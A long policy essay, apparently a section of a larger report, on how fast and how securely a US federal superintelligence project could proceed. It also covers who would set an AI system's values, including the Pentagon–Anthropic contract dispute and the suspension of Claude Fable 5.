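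Money has been the Genesis Mission's main problem. Between 15 and 20 federal agencies, depending on the count, have committed more than $5 billion. The Pentagon planned to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the next year. But both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, as FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in late 2026. A draft Senate bill would allow at most about $468 million for the department's Genesis work, less than 0.2% of the Stanford index's figure for private American investment in AI in 2025. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding" and that the mission would take a decade.

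### Private partners and early results

Genesis depends heavily on the companies that a federal superintelligence project would have to overtake or absorb. Its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia. Genesis can reach the hoped-for speed only with access to the big technology companies' AI supercomputers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Companies and other partners have committed $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to models rather than cash. The federal government supplies data, laboratories and scientific problems, while the private labs supply the most capable AI. This arrangement is close to the partnership Altman asked for.

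After several delays, the Energy Department showed its Genesis Mission platform in a recorded video at a Washington summit in 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that some people in the audience were disappointed. The platform lets a researcher log in once, choose a frontier model and start work without waiting for the usual government purchasing process. A private lab's employees would probably have had similar access from their first day, but officials said that a single login for so many institutions had been technically and administratively hard to arrange.

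Gil said the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects by late 2026. Most are first-phase projects with small teams. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. In a later round, the department gave $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). One would use AI to cut the design time for specialized chips from months to minutes. Teams have also prepared hundreds of federal datasets for AI, slow work that companies couldn't easily do themselves.

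These are respectable results for one year, but they are mostly preparation. FedScoop's review of that year described a platform, partnerships and grants, but no major scientific discovery. It will also be hard to tell whether Genesis has succeeded. Gil and the national laboratory directors declined to judge it by any single breakthrough, and economists have no agreed way to measure the productivity of research. Strategic Computing had a more testable goal, a pilot's assistant that people could see working or failing.

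Genesis is not an attempt to build superintelligence as defined here. The order never uses the word, and Gil has complained that people pay too much attention to the AI. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. By late 2026, though, some people were using "superintelligence" for AI of any kind. Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the order as a national effort to harness superintelligence, and ExecutiveGov uses "SI" for ordinary research software. This usage may come from the Trump administration, which chose the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for its talks with China.

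The department could still use Genesis as a starting point if a president ordered a superintelligence project. It already has secure sites, rules for vetting outside users and working agreements with most of the leading labs. It would need far more chips and researchers than it has now, and it would have to ask Congress, which has just refused it $1.2 billion, to fund them.

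## The speed of a federal project begun now

Suppose at the end of 2026 the president decided to build superintelligence and Congress agreed to pay for it. The project would need money, chips, researchers, electricity and protection from spies. The frontier labs and the cloud companies behind them already have most of the money, chips and researchers. A federal project could be quick only if it took these over without doing much damage, or if the government supplied something the companies couldn't get themselves.

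### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centers that American AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of the companies' own figures, shows that they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* puts American GDP at an annual rate of $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. With 5% growth over the next year, before adjusting for inflation, GDP would be about $32.7 trillion. The midpoint of the companies' forecasts, $730 billion, is about 2.2% of that.

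The assumed 5% growth is modest. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 6.2% for the latest quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that the investment firm Apollo Global Management made a similar calculation early in the year and expected spending of $646 billion, or about 2% of GDP.

Spending on Apollo peaked at 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project, according to the Congressional Research Service. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, uses 0.8% for the Apollo years, but that figure covers all of NASA.

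| Effort | Share of GDP in peak year | Same share of GDP in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $131 billion |
| Apollo program | 0.4% | $131 billion |
| All of NASA during Apollo | 0.8% | $262 billion |
| Four companies' capital spending in 2026 | 2.2% | $730 billion |

The four companies now spend about as much every two months as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year. This comparison somewhat overstates their investment in AI development, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and much of the new computing power will serve customers rather than train models. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 70% of such spending happens in the United States, which would reduce the American share to about 1.6% of GDP, still four times the peak of either program. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* likewise finds that the AI boom far exceeds both.

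Investors may not pay for this indefinitely. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for new equipment, fell by 70% over the past year to about $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The four lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

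Even so, the companies say they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined trillion dollars. Google alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases. Federal money would therefore do little to speed up the work while the boom lasts. It would matter a great deal if the boom ended, because the government can borrow even when private investors are too worried to invest. But Congress would have to approve the spending, and it has been reluctant to fund even the Genesis Mission.

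### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025, Berg and Ho published an estimate that an AI Manhattan Project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips and have plenty of money and political support. The run would use roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run they knew of. They thought training runs would reach this size about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

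They reached this figure in two ways. The simpler one starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, NASA's share of GDP at the time of Apollo:

- Four-fifths of the budget goes to computing hardware.
- A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year, and 30% more in each later year.
- The chips run for 100 days and achieve 40% of their theoretical speed.
- Less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

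Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second method projects how many AI chips Nvidia will sell to American customers and assumes that the project gets nearly all of them. That would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, and would allow a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure lies between these two estimates.

Companies are now spending on this scale without a national project. Google reported that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment. If that share held for all four companies, and 70% of their spending was in the United States, they would buy about $330 billion of hardware there this year. Berg and Ho assumed $230 billion a year for the whole country in their second method. The $330 billion is probably too high because Amazon's spending includes warehouses, and higher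 chip prices would reduce what the money buys. Still, Berg and Ho's assumption about the total supply of chips looks reasonable so far.

Their date looks much less reasonable for a project begun now, because the calculation allows three years for buying chips and only one remains before the end of 2027. The government could make up for the lost time only by taking over chips that companies had already bought and then connecting them. Google designs its own chips, while most other developers rely mainly on Nvidia's, and software written for one kind needs a lot of work to run efficiently on the other.

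Developers also have to learn how to use so much computing power. They usually increase the size of their runs in steps, because problems that don't appear in a small run can ruin a large one. Berg and Ho acknowledge this difficulty and suggest it was partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. A project that jumped 500-fold would have to skip most of those steps or squeeze them into a few months.

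Without the pooled chips, the government would be far behind the frontier. If the Energy Department spent all $468 million in the draft Senate bill on chips at 2025 prices, it could do a training run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Berg and Ho's first method. That is nearly three times GPT-4's compute but only a seventh of Grok 3's.

A federal project also has to move faster than the labs would without it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that computing power, investment and energy supply will keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Microsoft has already lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, a delay that more money wouldn't have fixed.

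### What merging the labs would gain

Pooling chips is the most obvious way for a government to go faster than the labs, and the gain is easy to estimate. Suppose that *k* labs each have the same amount of training compute, and that it grows *g*-fold every year. Merging them multiplies the largest lab's compute by *k* at once. A lab working alone would get there after *t* years, where *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *k*. Solving for *t* gives:

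*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

With three labs and fivefold growth, this is 1.10 ÷ 1.61, or 0.68 years. Merging the three would put them about eight months ahead.

| Growth in compute per year | Merging 2 labs | Merging 3 labs | Merging 5 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 12 months | 17.6 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 9.5 months | 13.9 months |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 8.2 months | 12 months |

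Berg and Ho similarly estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

The eight-month gain comes only once, so a transition that delays work by more than that wipes it out. If three labs stopped work for a year while lawyers, managers and security officers sorted out the merger, they would end up four months behind where they would have been without it. Working at half speed for 18 months would delay them by nine months and leave them one month behind. Groves could probably have managed a transition in time, but NASA and Boeing took two years just to agree on the price of a rocket stage.

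A perfect merger of three labs would extend a seven-month US lead over China to about 15 months, if progress kept pace with compute. If the merger halted work for a year, the lead would shrink to three months.

The merged project's advantage would also depend on how fast its compute grew after the merger. If its compute grew fourfold a year, while that of independent labs would have grown fivefold, the advantage would last almost five years. With threefold growth, it would last a little over two. A federal project could easily grow more slowly than the labs, since it would need new money from Congress every year and would no longer face competition.

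Real labs have unequal amounts of compute, which usually reduces the benefit of merging them. If the leader had half of three labs' combined compute, merging all three would only double the leader's compute and gain about five months. But labs use many of their chips to serve customers. A government that moved those chips to training would gain more than the formula implies, though it would lose the customers' payments and interrupt services that businesses rely on.

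The formula also leaves out the labs' discoveries. Suppose each of three labs had found a different trick that halved the compute needed for a given result. With all three tricks, the merged project would need a quarter of the compute that any one lab needs. At fivefold annual growth, that would put the project another ten months ahead, a larger gain than it would get from pooling chips. But researchers change jobs and talk to each other, so the labs probably know many of the same tricks already. Even then, a merger would keep them from running the same failed experiment three times. These are the best arguments for a merger, but outsiders can't measure either benefit because the labs keep most of their methods secret.

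### Researchers

Aschenbrenner thinks a few hundred core researchers could do the work at a secure site. The government would struggle to hire them as ordinary civil servants, because the main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Special programs let agencies pay some scientists and doctors more, but still far less than a leading AI researcher can earn. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

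Paying 500 researchers $10 million each would cost $5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the four large companies spend on buildings and equipment. Congress could authorize it, but its members would have to justify paying researchers 25 times as much as the president.

A contractor-operated laboratory avoids most of the federal pay rules. On a cost-plus contract, the government normally limits how much of each employee's pay the contractor can charge to it. That limit was more than $600,000 in 2025, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills. This freedom to pay more is a strong practical reason to prefer a contractor to a government-run laboratory.

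Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, considers staffing the biggest obstacle to government AI. He was responding to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group that proposed that the government build its own chips, data centers and models. The group hoped for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", and Lockwood replies that no such staff exists in AI. He thinks higher pay wouldn't be enough, because the best people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers.

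Lockwood worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry. He now has a commercial interest in the question, but he isn't hostile to public research. He praises the Energy Department's use of contractors to build its supercomputers, and thinks a fully federal operation would lose the flexibility they provide. His argument is much stronger against a new state laboratory than against a merger that kept researchers' teams and pay unchanged.

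Security rules would also cause the project to lose researchers. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and applicants normally have to be American citizens. Many of the labs' best researchers were born abroad, a large share of them in China, and some aren't citizens. If a third of the core staff couldn't get clearance, and a fifth of the rest left because they disliked the new employer, the secure site or the purpose of the project, only 53% of the core staff would remain. Those who left could take their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

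The government can waive its own rules. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team ran the first reactor in 1942, and the United States was at war with Italy. The government also cleared many other foreign scientists, at least one of whom was a spy. A president who considered superintelligence as urgent as the bomb could again accept more risk to get more talent, but would give up some of the security that was supposed to justify the project.

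Staff may matter less if AI does more of the research. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. If a few dozen people could direct a million automated researchers, the government would need to retain only those few dozen, and it could pay them almost any salary. Chips would then become the main constraint, which would favor a government that could pool them.

This argument is good for some future date, but a project begun now would lose its human researchers during the transition, while it still needed them. It would also have to take over the labs' best models, since the government has no automated researcher of its own. Labs left outside the project would benefit from automation just as much.

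Automation could also reduce the time gained by merging labs. If it made effective compute (raw compute multiplied by improvements in how efficiently developers use it) grow tenfold a year, merging three labs would gain less than six months. Each month would matter more, including any lost in the transition.

### Procurement, power and permits

Federal agencies usually have to invite bids, publish their criteria and give losing companies a chance to object. These rules are meant to stop officials from handing public money to their friends, but they can make purchasing very slow. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on a $10 billion cloud-computing contract called JEDI. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 it divided a replacement among four companies. The process took almost four and a half years, long enough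 for training compute to increase more than a thousandfold if it grew fivefold a year.

Officials can avoid many federal purchasing rules in an emergency. Operation Warp Speed relied heavily on agreements that are exempt from most of them, and Congress could extend these agreements to an AI project. The annual budget process is harder to avoid. During the 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, furloughed about 1,400 employees. A superintelligence project would need several years of funding in advance to avoid similar furloughs.

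A government could help most with electricity. Berg and Ho calculate that a centralized run of the size they describe would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. In 2025 they noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built its Colossus computing cluster in a little over four months, when 16 months was considered very fast. But an earlier Epoch report found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build.

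They suggest two ways around this. The government could concentrate in one place most of the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation that companies already planned to add in 2027, much of it for data centers. Or it could expand a large site already under construction, such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants. Bringing either site up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. They conclude that chips would hold up a national project more than power would.

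Berg and Ho may be too optimistic. They estimate that the new gas plants would cost only $8 billion, but money won't help if the manufacturers of turbines and transformers have no spare capacity. Priority orders would then only shift the delay to another customer, quite possibly another AI developer. Taking 6% of a state's power would also require new transmission lines and would be politically difficult once electricity bills rose.

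Still, the government has powers over power plants that no company has. The energy secretary can order plants to keep running in an emergency, and did so in 2025 to stop old coal plants from closing. The government also owns a lot of land, where it can bypass many local planning rules, though federal environmental law usually still applies. Lockwood notes in *government's role in AI* that in July 2025 the Energy Department announced four sites where private companies could build AI data centers and power plants.

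That offer went to private companies. The government can provide land, faster permits and priority for electrical equipment without taking over any research, so these benefits aren't really an argument for a federal project. They would speed up the labs just as much, and perhaps sooner, because the labs already have chips waiting for power. A national project would have an advantage only if officials were willing to do more for it than for a private company.

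### Keeping the weights from spies

RAND researchers have defined five levels of security for model weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* explains that the lowest, SL1, protects against hobby hackers and untargeted attacks by more advanced groups. SL2 through SL4 cover professional criminals, disloyal employees and routine operations by capable states. SL5, the highest, would have to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's best spy agencies, which might have more than 1,000 people working on cyber-espionage.

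To reach the highest security level, the developer has to keep very few copies of the weights, cut the computers that hold them off from the internet, vet everyone who can reach them, and check that nobody has tampered with the hardware before it arrives. Limiting how fast data can leave the building also helps. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take at least 11 days, giving guards a much better chance of noticing.

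Text takes up little space, so a connection that slow could still carry answers to several thousand researchers at once, though not to hundreds of millions of customers. This kind of security would be much easier for a federal project that built a model only for the government than for a company whose income depends on selling access to the public.

No frontier lab has shown that it can stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to protect its weights from criminals and most other attackers, but not from a state program that singled it out. Aschenbrenner complained in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) likens lab security to Swiss cheese, but it draws on the Harrises'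 report, so it isn't independent evidence. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was running an illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities. Little of this evidence shows how often weights have been stolen, and a lab might not know if its own had been.

The government has also had serious security failures. In 2015 officials disclosed that hackers, probably Chinese, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, including security clearance forms, from the Office of Personnel Management. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). A few years later a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which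 disrupted hospitals across Britain.

The stolen NSA tools are the closest comparison to model weights, because they were compact files that worked for anyone who had them. If the NSA couldn't keep its own weapons secret, a new AI project probably couldn't promise to protect its weights either. However, people hear about the government's failures but not the secrets it has kept. The government also has classified networks, trained investigators and intelligence about foreign spies that no lab can match. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* says closer work between AI companies and the national laboratories should benefit defense research but also carries security risks.

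Nobody has published a good estimate of how much strict security would slow AI research. Scientists would lose access to outside software and colleagues, wait for permission to use data, and have to work at a few approved sites. If this slowed progress by 20%, the project would lose about two and a half months a year, which would cancel the eight-month gain from merging three labs in a little under three and a half years. A 40% slowdown would cancel it in less than two years.

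If the Harrises are right that rivals share in an insecure lab's progress, a secure project could extend the American lead over China even if it took six months longer than the labs. It would have to be secure in practice, since a slow project that leaked would finish later than the labs and still let China share in its progress.

The physical sites may be the biggest problem for a fast start. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris said that dozens of data centers could become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary security standard. If half of the chips in a three-lab merger were in such data centers, the project could safely use only 1.5 times as much compute as a single lab, and merging would gain three months instead of eight. If two-thirds were, merging would gain nothing until the government had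 moved the chips to secure sites or built new ones.

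## Who would decide the values of a superintelligence

Even a fast and secure federal project would need someone to decide what the finished system should value. Altman could mean any of three things by a superintelligence in line with democratic values, and the case for a government project is stronger for some of them than for others.

"Aligned with democratic values" could describe the model's behavior, such as telling people the truth about how to vote, treating supporters of different parties alike and refusing to help anyone rig an election. It could also refer to command, meaning who may give the model orders, retrain it or switch it off. Or it could refer to correction, the ability of voters, legislators and courts to change both the model's behavior and the people in command of it.

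A developer can achieve good model behavior, elected control or the ability to correct mistakes without achieving the other two. A chief executive might own a perfectly behaved model but be free to retrain it the next day. An elected president might use a model to spy on opponents. The Manhattan Project had an elected commander, but its secrecy left Congress almost no chance to correct anything. The ability to correct a system seems the most important of the three, because people who have it don't need to get the system's values right the first time.

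### How the labs write down values

OpenAI publishes its intentions for how its models should behave in the Model Spec, first released in 2024. Much of it concerns whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the person using it. If a bank restricts its chatbot to banking, a customer shouldn't be able to talk it into writing poetry, and the bank shouldn't be able to make it help with a biological weapon. Under the Model Spec, the models should also take an objective point of view on political questions and must not be used for persecution or mass surveillance.

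Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. The version published in January 2026 explains the reasons for good behavior more than it lists rules, because Anthropic hopes this will help Claude handle situations the company didn't foresee. One of its few absolute prohibitions forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is using fair means to gain power, is acting openly, and can still be checked by courts, elections and the press. These criteria define democratic values much better than Altman has.

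Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the documents that describe how their models should behave, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and can rewrite them whenever they like. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow and trained an experimental model on their answers. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec. In both cases the company chose what to ask and what to adopt. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-purpose models, so specialized versions may follow different rules.

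The government also sets values as a buyer. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. His order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that shouldn't distort a model's answers. Suppliers can show compliance partly by disclosing their models' instructions and test results. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

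An official has to decide what counts as neutral, even if few people would object to neutrality in principle, and the next president could call different ideas dogma. In a federal project, officials would write the model's highest rules themselves rather than just choose between products. The system's values could then change with the party in power every four or eight years. That would be a form of democratic correction, but an alarming one if hospitals, courts and the army all relied on the same model. Congress could make the rules more stable by writing them into law, but any mistakes in them would also last longer.

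### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Kevin Roose, co-host of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, worried that the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization, according to Futurism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two rulings in the dispute so far, gives the most detailed account.

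Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

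In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude, with permission for "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on autonomous weapons and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

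On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

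Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, had written the memo justifying it. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

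### What the government can compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether it would have worked. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can generally reject a priority order under the act if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were among its usual terms. The Pentagon could reasonably have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, since Anthropic enforced the restrictions only through the contract.

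The government would have a weaker case if it ordered a lab to train new values into a model. That looks more like demanding a new product, and the lab could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech. Courts haven't settled whether training a model counts as speech.

Taking over a whole company would be harder still. The original 1950 act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had acted illegally when he seized the country's steel mills without permission from Congress, even though the United States was fighting in Korea. A president who wanted to nationalize the labs would therefore almost certainly need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly. Anthropic alone was reportedly worth more than $900 billion by September 2026,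 according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. That is more than the four largest cloud companies expect to spend on buildings and equipment this year. Researchers could still resign after the government bought their lab.

### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to blacklist Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the two designations on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public and hadn't given it a fair chance to respond. The government had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but it had largely dropped this claim by the time of the ruling, because the company cannot change, shut down or observe a model that the Pentagon has deployed.

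In Washington, two of the three judges on a panel of the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract dispute |
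| Result for Anthropic | Won, with a permanent injunction | Lost |

The law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

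Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. Under Katsas's reading, an administration could treat almost any of those refusals as a supply chain risk. National Law Review points out that the same logic could apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Katsas's reading would give the executive branch a good deal of influence over the values of private models without a stake in any lab, at least where the labs want federal business.

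On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Washington designation remains in force in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, so contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

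The administration hasn't been consistent about the danger. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports that Lin cited. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that the administration is "not entirely aligned" on the company.

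### Each side's democratic argument

The Pentagon's argument is about who commands the military. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." According to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in Washington also argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. If so, a general could need a company's permission to continue in the middle of an operation.

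Anthropic's argument is mainly about whether the law can be corrected in time. "All lawful uses" is only as democratic as the law, which can be years behind the technology. For example, federal agencies already buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. Officials could never read all of those records, but an AI system could combine them into a file on every citizen before Congress had debated whether to allow it. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, also warned that the Washington ruling would let any administration punish companies that fell out of favor, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

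The Pentagon has the better argument about who commands the military. But it could have bought its AI from someone else, as Lin agreed it was free to do, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The blacklist went much further than changing suppliers. If Lin is right about the motive, officials used it to frighten a critic, and doing that makes a democracy worse at noticing its own mistakes.

OpenAI's military contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, according to the company's July principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very much like the ones that led to Anthropic's blacklisting, which makes the dispute harder to understand. The exact terms may differ, and in a leaked memo Amodei called the safeguards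 in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." The Pentagon may also have objected more to Anthropic than to the limits themselves.

Both sides could withstand this dispute because the Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out, and Anthropic had other customers. Neither would be true if only one superintelligence existed. A private owner could then overrule the government by refusing to sell, while a government that owned it would never need a company's agreement.

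### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It relied on its authority to control exports for national security. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, not only foreign nationals, late that evening, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

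The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't block only foreigners.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls of this kind. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could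 use Fable 5 again the next day.

The executive branch took a leading model away from its users within hours, without owning any of the company or going to court first. It couldn't rewrite the model's values this way, but a company that has lost its best product for almost three weeks will probably listen more carefully to officials in the future. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

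### Voluntary review and public shares

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed a much gentler executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had a 90-day review period, but Trump canceled the signing hours beforehand after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to warn that it would slow American labs, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Three wealthy men with interests in AI thus had more influence on the rule than Congress, which had no part in it.

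Public ownership would give the government a more lasting claim on the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the public half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His bill would also let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Trump prefers what he calls a partnership, and officials have discussed a version in which companies would voluntarily hand over some shares and the government might pay dividends to households. Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026).

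Only Sanders's plan would give the public a say in how the labs behave. Dividends from a small stake, such as the 5% OpenAI has discussed, would make people richer without changing the Model Spec. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues for even less public control. It proposes that an independent public fund hold any shares, with limited or no voting rights and no power over what models say, because a government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to investigate it. These are sensible protections against corruption, but they also remove the control that supporters of public ownership want.

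The government's voting shares have the opposite problem, because they would carry the same vote whoever is president. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, monitor citizens and make access to services depend on approved behavior. Sacks, a technology investor, was worried about conservatives in particular, but a Democrat could have the same fear about Trump.

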